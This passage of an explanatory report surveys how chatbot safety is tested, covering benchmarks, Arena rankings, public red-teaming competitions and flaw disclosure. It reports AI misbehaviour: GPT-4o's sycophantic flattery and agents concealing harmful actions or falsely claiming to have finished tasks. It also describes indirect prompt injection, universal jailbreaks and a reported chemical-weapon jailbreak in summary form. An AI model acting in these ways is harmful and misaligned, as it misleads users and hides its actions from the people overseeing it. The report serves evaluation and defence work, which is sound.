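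Dependence between attempts can also help the attackers. Testers learn from near misses and improve each other's ideas, so the five-hundredth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first, and the formula will underestimate the crowd's chance of success. Repeated attempts within one conversation are also dependent, because they share the earlier messages. The developer may block a technique halfway through testing. People who stop as soon as something works, then report only their final run of attempts, will make the success rate look higher than it is. Organised competitions avoid part of this problem by logging every attempt.

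### Benchmarks by volunteers and very small teams

A benchmark provides some of this discipline in advance. Its maker fixes the questions, asks every model the same ones and grades all the answers by one rule, so nobody can quietly discard failed attempts. Individuals created two well-known benchmarks in 2025.

A pseudonymous developer, xlr8harder, launched SpeechMap in April 2025 to track which political speech chatbots refuse to produce. SpeechMap sends chatbots written requests on contentious subjects, such as politics, historical narratives and national symbols, and a language model classifies each response as compliant, evasive or a refusal. xlr8harder acknowledged that errors on the providers' side add noise and that the grading model may have political biases. The results also depend on the choice of requests, since a set that mostly reflects American controversies will reveal little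 about what a chatbot refuses to discuss in Hindi or Polish.

Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech published a few months later, measures whether a model encourages a user's delusions. Because this harm develops over a long exchange, Paech had another language model play a trusting, suggestible user in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. A third model then read the transcripts and marked where the chatbot pushed back or calmed things down, and where it flattered the user or endorsed the delusion. The method is cheap to run and repeatable, and no vulnerable person has to take part. But nobody knows how closely the simulated user resembles a person in crisis, and the original grader, GPT-5, was also one of the models being tested, so it may have favoured answers in its own style.

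Neither benchmark had a budget for expert graders, so the main check is that both makers publish the models' responses, and a sceptical reader can regrade a few dozen of them. It is also useful to use graders from competing companies, rerun the whole test, and have several people label a sample independently, as Xinyue Shen and colleagues did with their 400 prompts. Developers can train on published questions, however. A hobbyist can prevent this by keeping the questions secret, but then readers have to take the results on trust.

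### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has the public grade AI models instead of using another model to do it. It began in 2023 as a project of the research organisation LMSYS and became a company with outside investors in 2025. By late May of that year, Arena counted more than three million votes on over 400 public models, and more than 300 pre-release tests.

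A visitor to the site writes any request and receives answers from two models chosen by the site, labelled Model A and Model B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can continue the conversation and then vote for A, for B, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

Simply counting wins would reward models that met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor one strength score. If A and B have strengths ξA and ξB, the formula, in the notation of Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, is

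P(A beats B) = e^ξA / (e^ξA + e^ξB)

Software finds the set of strengths that best fits all the votes together. Two models that never met can still get comparable ratings through opponents they share. Arena then stretches the strengths onto the range of Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. On the standard Elo scale, which ElementsHQ's *Rating System* sets out, the expected result depends only on the gap between two ratings, R:

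P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

A lead in the ratings can be real but small. IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon first overall for 5–11 October 2026, with 1525 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 second, with 1507. The error margins were 9 and 8 points, so the lead was probably real. But an 18-point gap means that Argon would win only about 53 of every 100 decisive votes against Claude. (The scaling in a technical note by Arena, read literally, gives a figure nearer 51.) In the coding ranking, one point separated second place from fifth, with margins of 6 to 16 points, so the scores don't establish which of those four models was better.

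The top position is fragile for the same reason. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes an older Arena dataset in which removing two votes moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a far weaker model. The dataset contained 57,477 votes, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. On MT-bench, where experts judge answers to 80 carefully written questions, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 judgements to change the leader. The two Arena leaders were versions of the same model, so the result is better evidence against announcing a winner than against the ranking as a whole.

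The formula also makes assumptions that real votes don't quite satisfy. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. Someone using the ratings to decide whether to upgrade would therefore underestimate the difference between versions, although correcting for this barely changed the order of the ranking. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley-Terry ratings were accurate only when each model had been in a similar number of comparisons. In the October ranking, Argon had 4,892 votes, while one older Claude model had 84,095.

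Voters may also prefer a long answer with headings and bold type to a short, correct one. Arena includes length and formatting as separate terms when it calculates ratings, so that a model's rating should reflect its strength without those effects. A similar term can't correct for a preference for confidently wrong answers, because Arena has no record of which answers are right.

### The dispute over private testing

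The most damaging criticism was that some developers tested many unreleased versions privately on the site and published only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which analysed two million Arena contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Meta had 27 private variants on the main site before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the ranking for images. Google had 10 on the main site, and the academic labs had none.

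Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical, because every rating is partly luck and the highest one usually reflects good luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two versions that did differ scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

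Singh and colleagues also object to how Arena distributed the data its volunteers produced. Each contest gives the developers involved a new request from a real user and, in some cases, the vote. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of all contests, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3%. The researchers then trained models on varying shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also counted 205 models that Arena had almost entirely stopped showing, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

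Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and they disclose that the treatment of Cohere's models there prompted the study. That is a reason to check the study's numbers, which the ranking's operators did.

In its reply, Arena argued that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and let any provider submit as many variants as capacity permitted. It had tested nine variants for Cohere since January 2025. Arena also noted that ArenaHard uses an AI grader and 500 fixed questions, so the gain there was not a gain in Arena votes. This is a fair correction, though Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two. The sides hardly differ on the distribution of data. Arena gave an official share of 40.9% for open models and contrasted it with the paper's figure of 8.8%, which leaves out models such as Llama, whose weights are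 downloadable but whose licences are more restrictive. The paper's own shares for both kinds of open model add up to 38.6%.

The two sides disagreed much more about how much private testing raises a score. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, which can't both be right. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between models. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Arena also noted that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped.

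The overlap confirms that the 17-point gap was luck, but the criticism still stands because a developer who picks the highest score benefits from that luck. By a rough calculation, with an error margin of 21 points, similar to that of the identical copies, the better of two scores would on average be about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high. More votes shrink the margins, and fresh votes after release remove the bias, so Arena is probably right that chance alone doesn't produce lasting gains of 100 points.

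Fresh votes can't correct for a model that its developer has tailored to Arena's voters, though. Meta's first Llama 4 entry was an experimental version customised to appeal to human raters, not the version people could download. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces. They added the downloadable version to the site and published more than 2,000 of the contests. Willison was unconvinced by their later reply to the paper because it didn't address the scores companies could hide. A discarded variant's low score would have helped the public judge how reliably a company builds good models.

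### Arena's position in late 2026

Arena has since adopted some of the five reforms that Singh and colleagues proposed. It now keeps a public list of retired models. In its 2025 reply, it promised to label a score provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Under the policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena goes further and labels any model tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score at launch, before general release, must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release and make it publicly available within two weeks.

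The central demand remains unmet, because developers may still test several variants, with no fixed limit beyond the site's capacity, and may withdraw one before its test finishes. Arena sends developers the results privately and shares the conversations to help them improve their models. Readers of the ranking therefore still can't tell how many attempts preceded a high score. A single jailbreak screenshot is hard to interpret for the same reason.

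Arena has been more open about its own mistakes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 it found two biases in a new source of votes. People favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a correction for each. It has also begun to rank AI agents by what happens during real tasks, and in October it launched an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a job.

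Those measures also needed fixing. One was meant to show how well an agent responds to correction, but it gave agents no credit for getting things right the first time and gave those that made more mistakes more chances to pass. Another used simple rules that sometimes counted a search with no results as an error and missed real errors. Arena rewrote both within two weeks in the autumn of 2026 and explained why, which is more than the maintainers of most volunteer benchmarks do.

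Outside researchers keep finding weaknesses in rankings like Arena's. Fleisig and colleagues showed in November 2026 that people who want to promote a particular model can substantially distort them. Arena ratings are still useful evidence of which answers a large, self-selected public prefers, but they are not evidence of safety. An episode at OpenAI shows how much the answers people prefer can differ from safe ones.

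### The GPT-4o update that users liked in testing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them relied on it for personal advice. The company's longer account, published on 2 May, is unusually frank about how the update came to be released.

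OpenAI checked updates with automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and with safety tests that concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model too, in sessions the company informally called "vibe checks".

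The automated tests generally looked good, including those for behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some staff testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, though the company had discussed the risk for some time. Managers gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague concerns and launched the new version, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

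The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users soon complained that the model had become obsequious. OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI cites both user feedback and its own monitoring, its account doesn't establish that users alone forced the reversal.

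The sycophancy was common enough that finding it didn't take a crowd. People in OpenAI's A/B test were probably seeing it all along, but adding more of them would not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring whether they liked the answers. The training had a similar fault. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Members of the public instead compared the new replies with what a sensible friend would have told them, and posted the ones that fell short.

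Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. The newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic to the managers. It points out that odd models are common during development, that testers struggle to say what is wrong with one, and that relying on such judgements feels risky. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to offer some updates to volunteers first, and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the A/B results are good. Its account omits how often the same testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so nobody can calculate from it how many harmless releases the new rule would delay.

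## Public competitions and government-backed exercises

In a public exercise, the organiser gives many volunteers the same systems and tasks, and can log every attempt, including the failures. Most exercises fall between informal evaluation and funded oversight because volunteers do the testing, while a sponsor, usually a developer or a government, funds the exercise and decides what they test.

### How an exercise runs

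*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and visits to three public events. It describes most exercises in four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, ask them to provoke undesirable behaviour, and analyse what they find. Organisers have to make several decisions along the way, as a health ministry and a pharmacy chain would if they invited the public to attack the chain's chatbot for a weekend.

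1. They recruit testers. An open call in English will attract people with a free weekend and an interest in AI, but probably nobody who would notice the wrong children's dose in Polish.
2. They grant access, either to the website that customers use or to the bare model with its filters off. Testers will probably find more failures in the bare model.
3. They set the tasks. "Get the chatbot to reveal a lethal dose" produces results that are easy to compare, while "find anything wrong" can turn up problems nobody predicted.
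4. They collect submissions, saving either every attempt or only the conversations that testers send in as successes.
5. They judge the submissions, with the help of pharmacists, a computer program or another language model, and decide how bad an answer has to be to count.
6. They release the data to the chain, the ministry, approved researchers or everyone. Publishing working attacks could help criminals, but withholding them stops outsiders from checking the results.
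7. The chain retrains the model, changes a filter, turns the best attacks into a permanent test, or does nothing.

### DEF CON in 2023 and 2024

The first large public exercise in testing chatbots took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, later counted 2,244 participants, who held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models.

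The organisers based the event on risks that the US government had already listed in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and its framework for managing AI risk. Before they had finished analysing the results, the White House nevertheless declared in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that the event had shown how well outside red teaming could identify novel risks. The organisers planned to give the data to the companies and then publish a full report. They also hoped to let approved researchers see the data.

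The public report followed in 2024 and was more modest, describing itself as "a preliminary exploration", according to the *Foreign Policy* article *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024). Humane Intelligence's researchers also said that public red teaming was neither a catch-all nor a substitute for other measures. The exercise had covered only text, so it provided no evidence about fake photographs or cloned voices.

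The organisers of the 2024 event, Generative Red Team 2, chose OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as the only target. *To Err is AI* (2024) recounts that they began by telling a packed room of hackers that none of them would find flaws in it. 495 people took part. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged their reports and paid for those that showed a need to change the model's documentation, which describes its purpose, capabilities and hazards. A shocking answer from the model qualified only if it showed that the documentation had misled users or left something out.

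This rule let the organisers try out a proposed procedure for reporting AI flaws, modelled on the way hackers report security holes. It also meant the findings could lead to changes in the documentation, because the same panel decided what those changes should be. The hackers' work therefore improved what OLMo's makers told users about the model, though not necessarily the model itself.

### The ARIA pilot

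In September and October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Humane Intelligence organised the public part, which any US resident aged 18 or over could join online. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make a film and television guide give away plots, a meal planner give harmful advice about food, and a travel adviser invent facts.

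NIST chose these mild tasks to stand in for more serious risks. A spoiler represents private or dangerous information, and a meal that ignores someone's allergy represents the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias. NIST could therefore open the exercise to anyone without asking strangers to extract weapons advice. But a model that reveals the end of a television series may still reliably withhold dangerous instructions, since developers put far more effort into preventing their disclosure.

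*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), NIST's report on the pilot, covers seven applications from five organisations. Besides red teaming, the pilot included scripted tests with fixed questions and "field tests", in which people used the applications normally. An application could break its guardrails by releasing forbidden content or by withholding permitted content, so a chatbot that refused everything would fail. Many tests of safeguards do not check for excessive refusal.

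The appendices that NIST (2025) published with the report show how hard it was to judge the results. Annotators read 508 conversations from the three kinds of test and made 964 risk assessments. They found a guardrail violation in 185 assessments and none in 445. They couldn't tell in 111, and in 223 an earlier answer had left the question open. A smaller "calibrated" set, presumably made after the annotators had aligned their standards, has 49 violations in 267 judgements, or 18%. All these figures mix deliberate attacks with ordinary use, so none of them is an attack success rate.

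Attackers didn't always produce worse behaviour than a fixed script. On the question about broken guardrails, which NIST scored for risk from 0 to 10, one travel planner scored 3.00 with the script and 3.87 under attack, but one meal planner scored 5.33 with the script and 4.24 under attack. A few well-chosen ordinary requests, such as a barbecue menu for someone with coeliac disease, can expose a fault as readily as an attack.

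The pilot mainly produced a method of measurement. NIST's lead for ARIA told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the programme was for research and wasn't designed for oversight or certification. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of the same kind.

### CAMLIS and the unpublished report

Humane Intelligence then ran an in-person exercise in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, in Arlington, Virginia. Four companies successfully applied to have their models or products tested. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the organisers recruited testers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot, though the press reported about 40 testers. The testers worked in two teams and looked for six kinds of harm taken from NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI. They were also supposed to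 judge whether the guide was useful for red teaming.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, summarising a *WIRED* investigation, says the testers targeted Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence. In two days they found 139 new ways around the safeguards. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups, and other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The testers reportedly found some categories in NIST's guide too vague to use. Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 139 were serious or what "new" meant.

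A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the testers wrote up the vulnerabilities but that the report was never published. The participant dates this to January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office, and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. Several people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that the report was withheld to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. NIST and its parent department, Commerce, declined to comment.

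There is strong evidence that the report exists and stayed unpublished, but the evidence about the motive is weaker because it comes from unnamed people who disagree on the details. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity. Another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had also been very difficult under President Biden, so the change of government may not fully explain why the report was withheld. In July 2025, the new administration's AI action plan called for this same kind of red teaming.

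Kennedy and colleagues outlined the exercise at the 2025 conference but listed no vulnerabilities and still referred to the government partner as "undisclosed". NIST's November 2025 ARIA report covers the online pilot and doesn't provide the missing details.

### Singapore's exercise in nine countries

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) designed its 2024 exercise around people whom English-language testing tends to miss. It worked with Humane Intelligence and with partner institutes in China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, and testers came through those institutions. The University of Tokyo (2024) lists six testers from Japan, who came from two universities, a national research centre, the country's AI safety institute and an industry association.

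The 54 experts who met in Singapore in November helped decide what they would look for. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes online workshops in which they discussed kinds of bias and chose the ones that mattered most in their countries, such as stereotypes about gender, religion or region. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* lists the top three concerns for each country. It also recommends consulting local people about how offensive an answer must be to count as harmful. A grader in California might not recognise an insult about a Vietnamese province or know how offensive it is.

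The experts tested four models in English and in their own languages: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Cohere's Aya, Meta's Llama 3.1 and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore built for South-East Asia. They produced more than 1,000 successful prompts, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. In December, over 300 people from seven of the nine countries joined an online round.

Campaign Asia reports that 86.1% of the biased answers took only one prompt and that nearly 70% were in regional languages. The first figure is a share of the biased answers, not of all questions asked, but it suggests that a user needs no skill or persistence to run into a stereotype. The second figure depends partly on how much testing people did in each language, so it's weaker evidence that the models behave worse outside English.

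According to Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*, IMDA published the results on 11 February 2025, less than two months after the last online session, to urge developers to fix their models. The repairs were up to the developers. Kennedy and colleagues, who include an IMDA official, say the exercise also provided useful data for new benchmarks, which Singapore's government was pursuing. In *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), Singapore's AI safety institute linked the work to joint testing by the international network of such institutes.

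IMDA has since repeated the exercise with a different target. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether finished applications leaked data. IMDA officials told GovInsider (*Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*) that safeguards that look robust in English can fail in other languages, and that many safety evaluations still rely on English benchmarks.

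### Gray Swan's competitions

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, recruits people already skilled at breaking systems. Its two best-documented competitions mainly tested AI agents. An agent reads emails, web pages and files as it works, and an attacker may have planted instructions in any of them. If the agent follows those instructions, the attack is an *indirect prompt injection*. In the competitions' simulations, a successful attack might make an assistant disclose another patient's medical records or make a coding agent insert a security hole into a company's software.

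*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers the first competition, which the UK AISI sponsored with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers its successor. The rates per attempt in the table were calculated by simple division.

| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
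|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 (37 in the main results) |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The two competitions set different tasks, so their similar success rates don't show that security stayed the same. The first also allowed direct attacks, in which the entrant was the agent's own user. In the second, an attack usually succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave its user a reply that concealed it. For example, if an assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, the user may not find out until the deadline has passed.

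The success rate also depends on how the organisers count. In the second competition, entrants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack to the judges. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 that entrants submitted. Zou and colleagues report an average of 12.7% for the first competition because they count successes per user session, and there were evidently far fewer sessions than attempts.

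All 22 models in the first competition failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour the entrants targeted. In the second, entrants succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They still made Claude fail in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. Newer models have since replaced both, but Claude's results show how a crowd can find failures that are rare in any single attempt.

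Gray Swan gave entrants advantages that a real attacker would rarely have. Entrants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew what they had to make the agent do. Gray Swan also asked for the extra filters that some developers put around their models to be turned off, and it disabled most models' chains of thought. But each attack had only one turn, so entrants could not adapt to the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability and warn against reading them as the rate at which real attacks succeed.

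Anthropic proposed the second competition and commented on its design, and its model came out best. Entrants saw random names in place of the models' real ones, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, so loyalty to a developer and uneven attention are unlikely to explain the ranking. The choice of scenarios could still have been biased, but Gray Swan developed them with several competing developers and the UK AISI.

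The judging also had weaknesses. In the first competition, software made the initial decisions and experts from the UK AISI could settle appeals. In the second, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model usually scored how well the reply concealed it. Gray Swan chose the pass mark from experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. It also ran each attack only once per model. When it later repeated a sample of winning attacks on the same models, many failed.

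These competitions produced lasting tests. Gray Swan turned 4,700 attacks from the first competition into a benchmark called ART and ran it on 19 models, including some that hadn't taken part. With one try per scenario, the attacks produced violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten tries, the rate rose to nearly 100% for most models. Gray Swan keeps the attacks private.

After the second competition, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while the UK AISI and CAISI received all the attacks. The public got the software for running the tests, along with 95 attacks on Qwen, an Alibaba model. None of those 95 worked on any closed model. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the agency will use the data to improve its own security measurements, so official testing will draw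 directly on volunteers' work.

It's harder to show that the competitions made any model safer. Of 2,679 collected attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't taken part, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a clear improvement against known attacks, but Google may have achieved it without the competition data. Developers now treat the competition as a regular test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then in April, June, July and August. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty in which entrants attack agents in the form customers use, which should address some of the doubts about realism.

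### Tests that a developer runs on its own product

In its best-known public test, in February 2025, Anthropic left its filters on because it wanted to test them. These filters, called constitutional classifiers, check a model's inputs and outputs against written rules about forbidden content. In an earlier private round, 183 invited testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden behaviours. But that version of the filters also refused too many harmless requests.

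Anthropic then put a more practical version online for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to the company, 339 people took part and held more than 300,000 chats. Four got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one had done it with a universal jailbreak. The company paid out $55,000.

The private round didn't prove that the filters were unbreakable, and participants got through the later version during a week of public testing. But only one of the 339 participants found a universal jailbreak, across 300,000 chats, which suggests that the filters made the attack much more laborious. The test covered only one severe danger in detail, so it can't show how Claude handles medical advice or a user in crisis. Anthropic used classifiers of this kind to protect Claude Opus 4 at its release in May 2025, although it had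 been developing them for such a purpose all along.

OpenAI's August 2025 challenge was much less restrictive about what testers could find. The company had just released the gpt-oss models and offered $500,000 on Kaggle, a data science competition website, for previously unreported vulnerabilities. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, reports that the vulnerabilities OpenAI sought included deception, deliberate underperformance on tests, cheating to earn a reward, and misuse of tools.

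Weedon, who has led red teaming at technology companies, welcomed the challenge but objected that its emphasis on novelty left out known problems that still hurt people, such as sexual images of children, misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. It was also unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about and whether it had dealt with them. There is a reasonable case for paying only for new discoveries, since a prize for known faults would attract many duplicate reports. But a developer that asks only for new faults should publish a list of the known ones so that entrants can tell what counts.

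The results could also do less for gpt-oss than for a hosted chatbot because, as Weedon points out, OpenAI cannot withdraw downloaded copies or add a new safeguard to them. A finding could still help OpenAI build its next model, or help a company that runs gpt-oss protect its own customers. OpenAI promised a report and a public set of tests based on the confirmed findings. Weedon wanted OpenAI to also explain which findings led to changes and which it only recorded.

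### Whether these events are performances

Weedon worries that a red-teaming challenge may be "sophisticated accountability theater", in which the sponsor gets credit for inviting criticism but controls what happens to it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* raises a problem that better rules wouldn't solve. The public can test only systems companies have already built, and has no say over what they build. A practitioner who had taken part in red teaming told the researchers that "[n]obody knows how to red-team for normal users."

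Organisers reply that leaving testing to companies would be worse. Like CSET, Kennedy and colleagues think companies' own testing is too narrow, both in who does it and in the harms it covers. A national exercise can draw on people across the whole country, and it can help small firms that couldn't afford red teaming on their own. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* quotes one co-organiser of a public event as saying that safety "needs to be defined continuously by a broad range of people". Several of Kennedy's co-authors helped to run the exercises they were assessing, so their praise needs checking against the results.

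The claim about scale is convincing. Any developer would find it hard to hire almost 2,000 attackers for a month, and the data from Gray Swan's competitions would be hard to get any other way. CAISI also notes that a fixed set of attacks goes out of date, while participants invent new ones to suit the defence they face.

Diversity depends much more on the design. In Gray Swan's second competition, a few skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with hardly any changes. One person submitted every attack in the most successful family, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other four families also each came from a single person. The competition was valuable for finding rare talent, which is a good reason to keep entry open, but it is weak evidence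 that a diverse group of testers finds many kinds of fault. Singapore's exercise is better evidence, because testers from nine countries chose which harms to look for as well as doing the testing.

A public event can also be worthwhile partly as a performance. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* notes that these events teach people how to live with AI models and stay alert to their failures. Someone who has spent an hour getting an AI travel adviser to invent landmarks may check their next itinerary more carefully, even if the developer learns nothing. But this benefit goes to the people who attend, and a sponsor shouldn't present it as evidence that the product is safe.

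Kennedy and colleagues also argue that exercises serve the public interest better with a government partner. The record is mixed. IMDA named the four models and published its findings within weeks. Companies volunteered their products for attack at CAMLIS, but the public still hasn't seen the testers' report. A government can commit to publishing the findings before testing starts, when it doesn't yet know whether they will be embarrassing.

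## How findings are reported, ranked and repaired

The organiser of a competition collects entrants' attacks and passes them on. But a volunteer working alone has to choose a recipient, write a report that a stranger can act on, and wait for an answer. Software security has an established practice for this called *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the affected developers first and publishes after they have had time to repair the flaw. AI companies apply it more readily to ordinary security holes than to jailbreaks.

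### The route from discovery to repair

A volunteer might find a jailbreak that gets one company's model to search web software for weak points and write malware, then discover that the same technique works on a second company's model.

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system must first work out where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. OpenAI runs two of the systems, and Anthropic and Google run one each. The others belong to security bodies, public databases of AI failures, and 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which channels existed or which one suited a particular flaw. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Even fewer AI researchers knew about the bodies that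 coordinate repairs to ordinary software, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

Before filing a report, our volunteer may want to know whether she can stay anonymous and whether she can publish later. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems allow anonymity, while 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations. Their forms range from 7 fields, in OpenAI's security programme run through the company Bugcrowd, to 53, in the nonprofit MITRE's ATLAS. A short form is more likely to attract reports but gives the recipient less information. Because our volunteer must tell two developers, she has to fill in two forms with different questions.

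The recipient then *triages* the report, deciding whether it is in scope, how urgent it is and who should handle it. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google ask finders about this.

A report can also go without a substantive reply. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper found and reported to xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report, and a company can repair a flaw without answering the finder. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell when it would be safe to publish.

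Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits adds to developers' silence, because a written record of a known risk could help someone who later sues for negligence. Their guess is plausible, but they support it with a legal argument from 2024 and cite no case in which a developer ignored a report for that reason.

If the report gets through triage, the developer's staff try to reproduce the failure. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it (such as through a website or another company's product) and the user's location, which affects which laws apply. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

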